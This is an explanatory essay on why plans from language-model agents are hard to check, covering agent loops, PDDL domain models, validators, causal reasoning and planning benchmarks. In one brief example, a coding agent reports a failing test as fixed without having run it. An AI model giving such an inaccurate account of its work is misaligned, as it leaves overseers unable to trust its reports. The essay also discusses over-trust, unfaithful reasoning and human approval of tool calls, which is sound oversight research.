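# Why plans from language-model agents are hard to verify: opaque reasoning, weak causal models and over-trust

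## What checking an agent's plan requires

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. An LLM-guided agent uses such a model to choose actions, such as the next command to run on a computer or the next movement of a robot arm, in pursuit of a goal that a person has set. Many agents first write a plan, a sequence of actions meant to turn the present state of the world into one that meets the goal. The plan is in ordinary language, so anyone can read it, but it is harder to tell whether it will work because the text lists the agent's actions and mostly leaves out what each one will change.

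### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness, which is ordinary code that prepares the model's input, runs the tools and keeps track of the current state.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and a list of available tools. The model reads this text and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness runs any tool call and appends the output (the observation) to the text, and the model reads it all again. It may then continue with its plan or change it. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops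 when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In Codex, the agent records its plan by calling a tool with the plan and an optional explanation, and it updates the plan by calling the tool again. The loop ends with the agent's own report, something like "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The basic loop has no step that compares this report with the folder. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes an invented but familiar case in which a coding agent edits a file, breaks it again with a later edit, and then reports the failing test as fixed without having run it.

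The alternation of thinking and acting goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The paper enlarges an agent's set of possible actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is everything one can write in language. A "thought" is an action from L. It changes the text that the model reads at the next step but nothing in the outside world.

### One delivery, two plans

The field of automated planning is much older than language models and has an exact definition of a planning problem. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the new state T(s, a) after action a is taken in state s, a starting state, and a set of goal states G. A plan is a sequence of actions that, under T, leads from the starting state to a state in G.

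Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. A parcel lies in the mailroom at one end, and the goal is to have it in the lab at the other end, behind a closed door. The robot has one gripper. It can do six things:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the mailroom | Robot in corridor | Robot in mailroom |
| Return to the corridor | Robot in mailroom | Robot in corridor |
| Open the lab door | Robot in corridor, door closed, gripper empty | Door open |
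| Enter the lab | Robot in corridor, door open | Robot in lab |
| Pick up the parcel | Robot in same room as parcel, gripper empty | Parcel in gripper |
| Put down the parcel | Parcel in gripper | Parcel in robot's room, gripper empty |

A precondition is what must be true before an action can happen, and an effect is what the action changes. Whatever the effects column leaves out stays as it was. The whole table is a domain model: an explicit, written list of the available actions with their preconditions and effects. Planning researchers usually write domain models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues first developed in 1998 for a planning competition. The door looks like this:

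```
(:action open-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (robot-at corridor) (door-closed) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (door-open) (not (door-closed))))
```

Here is a plan that works, with the state after each step.

| Step | Action | Robot | Parcel | Gripper | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | corridor | mailroom | empty | closed |
| 1 | Open the lab door | corridor | mailroom | empty | open |
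| 2 | Go to the mailroom | mailroom | mailroom | empty | open |
| 3 | Pick up the parcel | mailroom | gripper | full | open |
| 4 | Return to the corridor | corridor | gripper | full | open |
| 5 | Enter the lab | lab | gripper | full | open |
| 6 | Put down the parcel | lab | lab | empty | open |

Most people's first plan would be to fetch the parcel, bring it to the lab, open the door and leave the parcel inside.

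| Step | Action | Robot | Parcel | Gripper | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | corridor | mailroom | empty | closed |
| 1 | Go to the mailroom | mailroom | mailroom | empty | closed |
| 2 | Pick up the parcel | mailroom | gripper | full | closed |
| 3 | Return to the corridor | corridor | gripper | full | closed |
| 4 | Open the lab door | *fails: the gripper is full* | | | |

The two plans contain the same six actions. If anything, the parcel-first plan reads better, because it follows the order a person with two hands would use. A validator is a program that steps through a plan against a domain model and reports whether every step is legal and the end state meets the goal. It rejects the parcel-first plan at step 4 and gives the reason. This requires no intelligence, since the program only looks up three conditions and finds that one is false.

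However, a validator is only as reliable as its table. If someone fits the lab door with a spring that shuts it when released, but doesn't update the table, the validator will still accept the door-first plan, even though the real robot will find the door closed when it returns with the parcel.

Checking a plan also depends on what is known about the starting state. Aghzal and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the agent sees the full state from tasks in which it sees only part and has to keep a belief about the rest. If a colleague may have closed the door while the robot was in the mailroom, even a perfect table doesn't show whether step 5 will succeed.

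### What today's tools declare

Most tools that agents now use come with far less information than the delivery table provides. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for offering tools to language models. Its current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lists the fields of a tool definition: a name, a title, a prose description, icons, an input schema, an output schema, and annotations. A schema constrains the form of the arguments, for example by requiring a room number to be a whole number. A condition such as the gripper being empty goes in the prose description, if it is stated at all. For a shopping-cart tool, the specification recommends stating in the description that "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity", so that the model can see it.

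A tool's annotations describe its effects. They include four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether it reaches beyond a closed domain. According to a blog post by the project behind the Model Context Protocol (2026), these hints guarantee little because they are optional, many servers omit them, and a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. The post distinguishes these hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. Even when accurate, the destructive hint doesn't specify what the tool destroys.

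Upreti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents in general, based on a qualitative reading of the literature rather than measurement. They use the term "world model" for whatever an agent maintains about its task, tools and surroundings. More broadly, the term means anything in a system, whether written down or encoded in its network, that lets it predict how the world will respond. In current agents, they write, the pieces of this model are spread across prompts, network weights, tools and controller code, where they are hard to inspect, and preconditions and effects exist as "natural-language descriptions".

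Retrying after an error can fix some faulty plans, but it doesn't help when an action succeeds and changes something nobody meant to change, because that action returns no error. When a tool call fails, the specification has the harness pass the error message back to the model so that it can try again. In the corridor, that would probably be fine. The robot fails to open the door, puts the parcel on the floor, opens the door, picks the parcel up and goes in. The retry works there because the failed step did no harm and returned an error.

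### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

A list of effects is a claim about what happens when somebody acts, so a record of what usually happens can't replace it. The standard account of this difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels.

The lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy is seeing, P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where we observe x. For example, sales records are enough to establish that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next level is doing, P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we intervene to make x happen. A shop can't tell from old sales what doubling a price would do, since earlier price rises happened in other circumstances. The top level is imagining otherwise, P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability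 that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact happened. Whether the aspirin stopped my headache is a question of this kind. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of data from lower levels is enough.

In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) describe a clinic where the rule matters. With their one free parameter set to 0.1, physicians give treatment A to the oldest 20 of 100 patients and treatment B to the other 80. The youngest 40 of the 100 would recover if given A, but only the youngest 30 would recover if given B. So in the records, 30 of the 80 patients on B recovered (37.5 percent), and none of the 20 on A did.

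A program trained on these records would predict that patients on A don't recover, and it would always be right as long as the physicians kept prescribing the same way. But the records are misleading as a guide to prescribing, because 40 of the 100 patients would recover if they all got A, and only 30 would if they all got B. A looks hopeless in the records because the physicians reserve it for people who wouldn't recover on either treatment. In the mathematics, do(A) means replacing the physicians' rule for choosing a treatment with the constant "A" and leaving everything else alone, and the records don't show what would happen then. The same model can also be used to answer a question at the top level, which is whether patients who didn't recover on one treatment would have recovered on the other. Of the fifty patients who got B and didn't recover, ten (numbers 31 to 40 in the line) would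 have recovered on A.

A causal model is a world model that still predicts correctly when someone deliberately changes something. The delivery table is a small causal model. Pearl remarks that planning programs get their knowledge of interventions from their designated sets of actions.

Every step of a plan is an intervention, so planning requires knowing what interventions cause. An agent could lack this knowledge if, for example, its model was trained on thousands of accounts of people deleting a folder without harm, but the accounts left out the reasons most of those people had for thinking the folder was disposable. Researchers still disagree about whether real language models have this problem. Pearl concluded in 2018 that the learning machines of the day could not answer questions about interventions that were new to them. But today's agents act and see the results, and their training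 text includes many reports by people who ran experiments, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Three ways to check a plan

A person can check the plan by reading it, but they must already know the preconditions and effects, know the present state, and keep track of both from step to step. Anyone who knows that the robot has one gripper can catch the mistake in the parcel-first plan, provided they think of the gripper when they read the step involving the door. Agent software relies heavily on this kind of checking. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the software show the user the call's inputs beforehand. The inputs are the command and its arguments, so the user has to work out what the command will do to the files. As of March 2026, according to the protocol's own blog post, no client displayed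 the four hints in its approval prompts.

A person can also check a plan by reading the reasoning behind it. Models commonly write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action, and Yao and colleagues listed as an advantage of their method that people can inspect this text to find the basis for a decision. To do this, the person needs access to the reasoning. In Bolin's Codex example, the harness receives a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The stated reasoning must also be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually determined the output. Even faithful reasoning can be wrong. For example, "I'll carry the parcel to the door and then open it" may be an accurate account of how the agent arrived at a plan that fails.

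Testing a plan against a model of the world requires only the plan from the agent, but someone else has to write the domain model, get the starting state right, and state the goal precisely enough for a program to recognise it. Planning competitions provide all three, which is why their results are so clear. None of them comes ready-made for an office network or a kitchen, and proposals for giving agents explicit models are largely about who should write the models and how. A trial run in a copy of the real system also tests the plan against a model, in this case the copy, and it goes wrong wherever the copy differs from the original, as the table did with the spring on the door.

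Together, these suggest that judging whether a plan will work requires knowing what its actions change. If the agent gives no account of this that anyone can inspect, the checker must supply one from memory, write one in PDDL, or build a copy of the environment. When the plan is fluent, the checker may not notice that this work still has to be done.

People often accept unexplained plans because the source has a good track record. Hardly anyone examines how a satellite navigation system represents the road network before following its directions. A track record is real evidence, but it is evidence at the level of seeing, because it shows only that plans from this source have worked in the conditions in which people have used it so far. That is a good reason to follow the next ordinary plan, but a weaker one when the conditions are new or when a single failure would do more harm than all the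 successes have done good.

### Wrong plans and plans nobody can check

People who worry about agents often confuse a plan being wrong with a plan being impossible to check. Anyone with the table can tell that the parcel-first plan is wrong. The door-first plan is right, but someone who doesn't have the table and has never seen the robot has no way of knowing that.

The two complaints call for different remedies. A more capable model writes fewer wrong plans, but it does not directly help a reader who has no table to check them against. It may even make checking harder, since the remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious. A domain model and a validator make the agent's errors visible without making it less prone to them. So a finding that language models now plan well is relevant to the complaint that their plans are wrong, but not to the complaint that their plans are hard to check.

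### Trust

Here, trusting a plan means accepting it and letting the agent act on it. Calibrated trust means trusting good plans and distrusting flawed ones. Over-trust, which some researchers call blind trust, means accepting a plan or action when the available evidence doesn't justify it.

Whether a reviewer has over-trusted a plan depends on their evidence for it, not on whether it works. Someone who approves the door-first plan because it is neatly written has over-trusted it, even though the parcel arrives. Calibration can be measured only over several plans. A reviewer who approves both delivery plans is right half the time, as is one who rejects both, and neither is calibrated. The second reviewer trusts too little. To distinguish either of them from a good judge, an experimenter has to know beforehand which plans are flawed, so the experimenter needs a table too.

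## Planning puzzles whose answers a program can check

Planning researchers have written tables of preconditions and effects for decades, mostly for puzzles. In 2022, some of them began giving the puzzles to language models. At first the models did so badly that several researchers concluded language models cannot plan. The best models now rival the programs that win planning competitions, and outscore them on one set of tasks.

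### Blocks on a table

The most familiar of these puzzles is Blocksworld. It has a few coloured blocks, a table, and one hand that can hold one block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The domain model has four lines:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | Hand holds X |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
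| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | Hand holds X, Y clear |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, Y not clear, hand empty |

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) put these rules into English, added a solved example, and asked language models for plans. In one task, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave a valid plan with six steps: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, unstack red from blue, put red down, pick up orange, stack orange on red. Moving red was unnecessary because nothing was on top of it. A classical planner (a program that searches through possible sequences of actions) finds a plan with four steps.

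PlanBench has eight kinds of test. Two ask for a new plan, and the others are about abilities that planning seems to depend on. These are the scores on Blocksworld, mostly over 600 tasks with three to five blocks:

| Test | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 (an earlier model) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Write the cheapest plan | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| Judge whether a plan works, and if not, why | 58.6% | 12.0% |
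| Predict the state after a series of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Continue a pattern found in example plans | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Reuse part of an earlier plan | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Solve a task again when its goal is reworded (three versions) | 58.0–87.0% | 60.5–77.8% |

Predicting the state is the test closest to checking a plan. The model receives a legal series of actions and has to describe the final state, which only requires applying each action's listed effects in order. GPT-4 succeeded slightly less often at this than at writing a valid plan. This is some evidence that it didn't write plans by working out the state after each step, although describing a whole state without a mistake may be harder than naming a few moves.

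### Taking away the names

Anyone who has handled blocks can guess most of the rule for "unstack" from the word itself, and so can a model trained on text by such people. A classical planner treats the word only as a label. Drew McDermott, who helped write PDDL, put disguised domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the entrants worked from the rules alone.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested language models in the same way in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. In their "Mystery" Blocksworld, picking up becomes attacking, unstacking becomes feasting, being on the table becomes "planet", and the hand being empty becomes "harmony". The rule that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block therefore becomes a rule that there must be harmony before an attack. A second version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits.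 Both versions have the same states and legal moves as the original.

GPT-3, the oldest model in the study, solved 6 of the 600 ordinary tasks and none of those with misleading words. GPT-4 solved 206 ordinary tasks when its prompt included a solved example, but only 26 with misleading words and 12 with random strings. Without an example, it solved 210 ordinary tasks, 1 with misleading words and none with random strings. The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary task each, and 39 found a valid plan.

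When the researchers swapped the example in the prompt for a different one, InstructGPT-3 began to fail tasks it had previously got right. Fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems brought its success rate to only about 20 percent. The researchers concluded that the models' successes came from matching patterns, since reasoning should still work when names change. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, an author of both papers, and other colleagues argued that language models cannot produce correct plans on their own because they have no internal world model. They said the models can still suggest plans for an outside verifier to check, an arrangement they called LLM-Modulo.

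The experiment shows only that GPT-4 depended on the names, and leaves open what it was doing with them. The 50 people were not given the Mystery tasks, so there is no human score for comparison. A person who had to keep remembering that feasting means unstacking would make extra mistakes while still reasoning, though GPT-4's fall from 210 to 1 is surely too steep to explain by distraction.

More recently, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of Blocksworld's terms while leaving the states and the shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with no renaming to 40 percent with every term renamed. The model never refused a task and kept producing plans, but more of the actions in them were malformed or illegal as more terms were renamed.

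### The models catch up with the planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which now includes models from 2026, uses far larger tasks than PlanBench. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the tasks in this paper go up to 477 blocks, with plans of more than a thousand steps. The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the answers. The domains include serving sandwiches to children with allergies (Childsnack), running a lift (Miconic), directing planetary rovers (Rovers), pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban) and collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate (Spanner).

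Each language model received the domain and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, the standard validator, checked every plan. The comparison was with three classical planners, which had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. They were LAMA, the usual baseline in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

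Among the planners, LAMA solved 204 of the 360 tasks, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to the planners.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
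|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

A lead of eleven tasks, with one attempt at each, is narrow. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is well behind in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, and its largest leads are in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. But even a tie would have refuted the claim that language models cannot plan. Corrêa and colleagues limit their claim to finding any valid plan, and say that classical planners keep a decisive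 advantage in finding the shortest one.

Names still matter, but much less than in 2023, and the effect varies by model. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer puzzles, GPT-5 solved 26 percent fewer, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, solved 41 percent fewer.

A model may still recognise a puzzle after every name in it has been replaced. In the reasoning text that Gemini's interface returns, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but it never identified the other four domains. If its score on the renamed tasks came from recognising old puzzles, the score should have dropped less in the domains it recognised. Renaming reduced the number of solved tasks by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. That is good evidence against recall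 as the main explanation, although a model might recognise a puzzle without naming it in its reasoning text.

The plans are also too long for the models to have plausibly memorised them. Several have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift. But a model can carry over a method from its training. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacks every block onto the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up, which is a well-known method. Using it on hundreds of blocks still requires keeping track of where each one is. The idea that language models retrieve is therefore partly right, but they retrieve methods, which they can apply to problems nobody has posed before.

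The language models need far more computing resources than the planners, which run on one processor core and usually finish within seconds when they succeed. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens (word fragments) on a disguised task.

### Perfect plans, then none

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were also as short as possible. They built Blocksworld tasks for which a formula gives the length of the best plan:

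C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

The sum is over T, the set of blocks in the tower that the goal describes. Depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. Removing each covering block takes two actions (unstack it, put it down). Placing each goal block also takes two (pick it up, stack it), except for the lowest, which is already on the table.

LAMA began to fail or produce needlessly long plans at around 25 goal blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for tasks with more than 100. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the puzzle as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of towers or stacking. Gemini still found the shortest plans, but it failed occasionally from around 90 goal blocks and consistently beyond 150.

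The formula works because no two goal blocks start in the same tower, so the solver can dig out each one separately. When the researchers put two goal blocks in every tower, Gemini solved roughly 58 percent of tasks, about as many as before, but its plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. It found the shortest plan in only 10 percent of those tasks, compared with 21 percent in the original version. The paper says that Gemini's successful plans in the original version always had the minimum length, which is hard to reconcile with the 21 percent figure, so the paper's claims about optimality need some caution.

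For anyone who relies on such plans, how Gemini fails matters more than its record length. According to Bohnet and colleagues, as the tasks grew, it went from perfect plans to complete failures, with a range in between where it solved some tasks and failed others of similar size. Its plans did not get gradually worse, so a user would not see a run of slightly clumsy plans as a warning.

### Where invalid plans break

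A validator also makes it easy to see how far an invalid plan gets before its first illegal step. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) measures this for eight models, run between June and September 2026 for the current version of the paper. About a third of the 16,000 runs timed out or gave no usable plan. Among the remaining runs, 58.3 percent of the invalid plans began with an illegal action.

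One of their examples has three blocks. Block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The solution is to pick up B and stack it on C. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, wrote:

1. Pick up C.
2. Stack C on A.
3. Stack B on C.
4. Stack A on B.

The first step is illegal because C is not on the table, so the hand would have to unstack it. The third step stacks a block that the hand never picked up. Every line looks like a Blocksworld move, and the plan includes the step that achieves the goal. Armony and colleagues find no clear sign in plans like this that the models track the state from one action to the next.

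But that average combines very different models. GPT 6 Sol wrote valid plans about half the time, and the small open model Qwen3 8B about one time in twenty. Stronger models also fail differently. In a domain about pointing satellites at targets, 97 percent of GPT 6 Sol's plans contained only legal steps, but only 39 percent reached the goal, so a reader looking for an impossible step would miss most of the failures.

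This study also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote valid plans only 46 percent of the time, on tasks much smaller than the ones where it beat the planners. The most likely reason is that three of the study's four prompts describe the puzzle in English, and only the fourth uses PDDL. With one solved example in the prompt, the eight models together produced valid plans 58 percent of the time in PDDL and 23 percent in English. In 2023, GPT-4 did better in English, solving 34 percent of Blocksworld tasks, compared with 12.5 percent in PDDL. Some of today's gap may come from the program that translates English plans back into PDDL, or from the discarded runs. Even so, scores from PDDL prompts are probably a poor guide to how well the same model handles a request in ordinary language.

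### Two abilities

Planning may also be more than one skill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions about planning domains to open models of up to 27 billion parameters and used a method from educational testing to ask how many separate abilities would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model that explained it best has two, and gives the probability of a correct answer as

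P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two terms are multiplied together, a high score on one ability cannot make up for a low score on the other. A version that added the abilities, so that one could compensate for the other, fitted hardly better than a single ability.

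Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities, which they call operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers whether an action is legal now and what it would change, such as whether the delivery robot can open the lab door while it holds the parcel. Structural enumeration concerns everything that could ever happen, such as whether the parcel can reach the lab at all, or whether some fact must become true at some point in every working plan, as "door open" must in the corridor.

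Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely changed. On questions about which actions can ever become possible, the models got about 3 percent right when they had to name the answers themselves and about 63 percent when they had to accept or reject candidate answers. Guessing would get about half of the accept-or-reject questions right.

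The researchers also tested where the difficulty lies by asking which facts can ever become true. Qwen3.5-27B could use a list of reachable facts fairly well but could rarely make one. It answered 57 percent of the questions correctly with ordinary written reasoning, and 70 percent when the prompt included a correct and complete list. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35 percent, mostly because the program misrepresented the puzzle or searched it wrongly.

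This matters for safety because many questions about agents are also about reachability, such as whether a set of permitted commands could ever destroy the backups. A model that is good at judging the next command may still be bad at answering them. But Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the flat line may not continue to models of that size.

### Plans without a guarantee

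A planning program is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Classical planners are normally sound because they add an action only when its preconditions hold according to the table. Many are also complete, given enough time and memory. A language model alone is neither sound nor complete. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. A language model combined with a validator in this way returns only plans that are valid according to the table. The combination is still not complete, because the model may never produce a plan that passes.

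The planner Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved and Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115, so their failure rates are close, but they fail very differently. A planner that runs out of time returns nothing. A language model that fails will often still return a plan, and without the validator, somebody has to check that plan to tell it from a good one.

The difference is clearest when no plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) included ten impossible tasks among its fifty, created by changes such as removing the only truck in a parcel's destination city. The models had instructions for declaring a task unsolvable, but did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at the impossible tasks. They almost never gave up on a task that had a solution (once in 1,440 attempts), so the problem was not confusion about how to declare a task unsolvable. The models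 were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their cheaper versions, none of which has special training for long reasoning, and newer models may well do better. A validator is only a partial remedy. It can reject each bad plan, but showing that no valid plan exists takes a complete planner or a proof.

### Tasks without a table

In all these experiments, somebody wrote the table of actions in advance and gave it to the language model in PDDL or in English. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues divided planning into discovery, which is working out what actions there are and what each one requires and changes, and ordering, which is putting actions into a sequence that works. They expected language models to be useful for discovery, because the models were trained on text about almost everything, but found them very bad at ordering. Strong models have since become good at ordering. The competition tasks don't test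 discovery, because the PDDL file already specifies the actions, their requirements and their effects.

An agent on an office network has to do both. It may do discovery very well for common commands, whose manuals are common in its training text. For a script that a colleague wrote last week, it may have only a name and a one-line description, and the renaming experiments show how much models can rely on names. A script called "clean-temp" that also deletes log files has a misleading name, like the actions in Mystery Blocksworld, but the name doesn't come with the true rules, which the Mystery prompt states.

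Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues came a little closer to real work by having agents carry out their plans step by step. The agents could look up the rules and the current state at any time, and an illegal action ended the attempt. The best score on solvable tasks fell from 77.5 percent for written plans to 40 percent, even though the researchers prove that acting step by step cannot be harder than writing the whole plan in advance, since an agent can write the plan first and then execute it. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3 percent of their actions, and in more than half of the attempts in which they acted, they never checked it. These were the same older models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on written plans will do as well when it acts.

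Writing a table for real work doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the table leaves things out. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues had a classical planner arrange a trip and language-model agents make the bookings. The planner's table covers places and means of transport, and the agents handle details such as prices and times. An agent can therefore make a booking successfully and still break the plan, for instance by choosing a flight that clashes with the rest of the schedule. The researchers added a module that checks the state after each booking and calls the planner again when something no longer fits, but they warn that agents reporting on the state can get it wrong.

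Corrêa and colleagues see language models' ability to work from incomplete descriptions as a good reason to combine them with planners. But if the table is incomplete, VAL will pass some plans that fail when run, as with the spring on the lab door. Someone would have to complete the table or run the plans to find out how often this happens.

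## Whether agents need causal models, and whether language models have them

An agent's network may encode what its actions change, even if nobody has written this down. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that it must if the agent performs well enough across a wide enough range of conditions. It is harder to establish whether today's language models are agents of that kind. Most of the evidence comes from written questions about cause and effect. Current models correctly answer nearly all of the best-known questions, but many of these give away their answers.

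### A model recovered from bets

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, describe an environment as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An agent sees some of the variables and makes a decision. It then receives a utility, U, a number that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. The agent's rule for deciding is its policy, and its regret is the utility it can expect to lose by not using the best policy:

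δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

Richens and Everitt then change the environment. They treat each change (a distribution shift) as an intervention, such as fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge each patient's risk from the first day, without making random decisions to see what happens.

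Their theorem is about agents with low regret under every such mixture. If the regret is zero, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including the arrows and all the probabilities. If the regret is at most δ, the decisions give an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and it may miss weak causes. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to decide with low regret.

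The proof relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a garden has a sprinkler and a path, and an agent wins 1 for correctly betting whether the path is wet and nothing otherwise. An observer can see the bets but not the garden. The observer announces that someone will hold the sprinkler on with probability q and will otherwise dry the path. If a running sprinkler leaves the path wet 80 percent of the time, the path will be wet with probability 0.8q. An agent with no regret bets on "dry" until 0.8q passes one half, at q = 0.625. The observer sees the bets switch there and can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to get 0.8, the probability that a running sprinkler leaves the path wet.

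Two more rounds of bets complete the model:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Bets switch at q = | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler held on | Path dried | 0.625 | Path wet 80% of the time with sprinkler on |
| Sprinkler held off | Path soaked | 0.714 | Path wet 30% of the time with sprinkler off |
| Sprinkler left alone | Path dried | 0.833 | Path wet 60% of the time overall |

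The sprinkler must affect the path, because 80 percent differs from 30 percent. The last row also shows that the sprinkler normally runs 60 percent of the time, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

In a second garden, a lamp turned on by a moisture sensor replaces the sprinkler, but the records are the same. The lamp is on 60 percent of the time, and the path is wet 80 percent of the time when the lamp is on and 30 percent when it is off. Holding the lamp on doesn't affect the path, which is still wet 60 percent of the time, so a good agent's bets switch at 0.833 instead of 0.625. An agent that knew only the records could not tell the two gardens apart and would bet badly in at least one of them.

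A real agent has some regret, so its bets may not switch exactly where an optimal agent's would. If it loses up to 0.05 per bet, the switch may happen anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer can place the 80 percent figure only between 76 and 84 percent.

Some of the theorem's conditions are mild. The best decision has to depend on the environment, and the proof excludes finely balanced cases, such as a cause that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average. Two other conditions are more restrictive. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable that matters, and its decision must not affect those variables, as with a bet on the path. The second condition allows prediction and classification but excludes most plans, since plans are meant to change things. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to work without that condition.

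### Many goals instead of many environments

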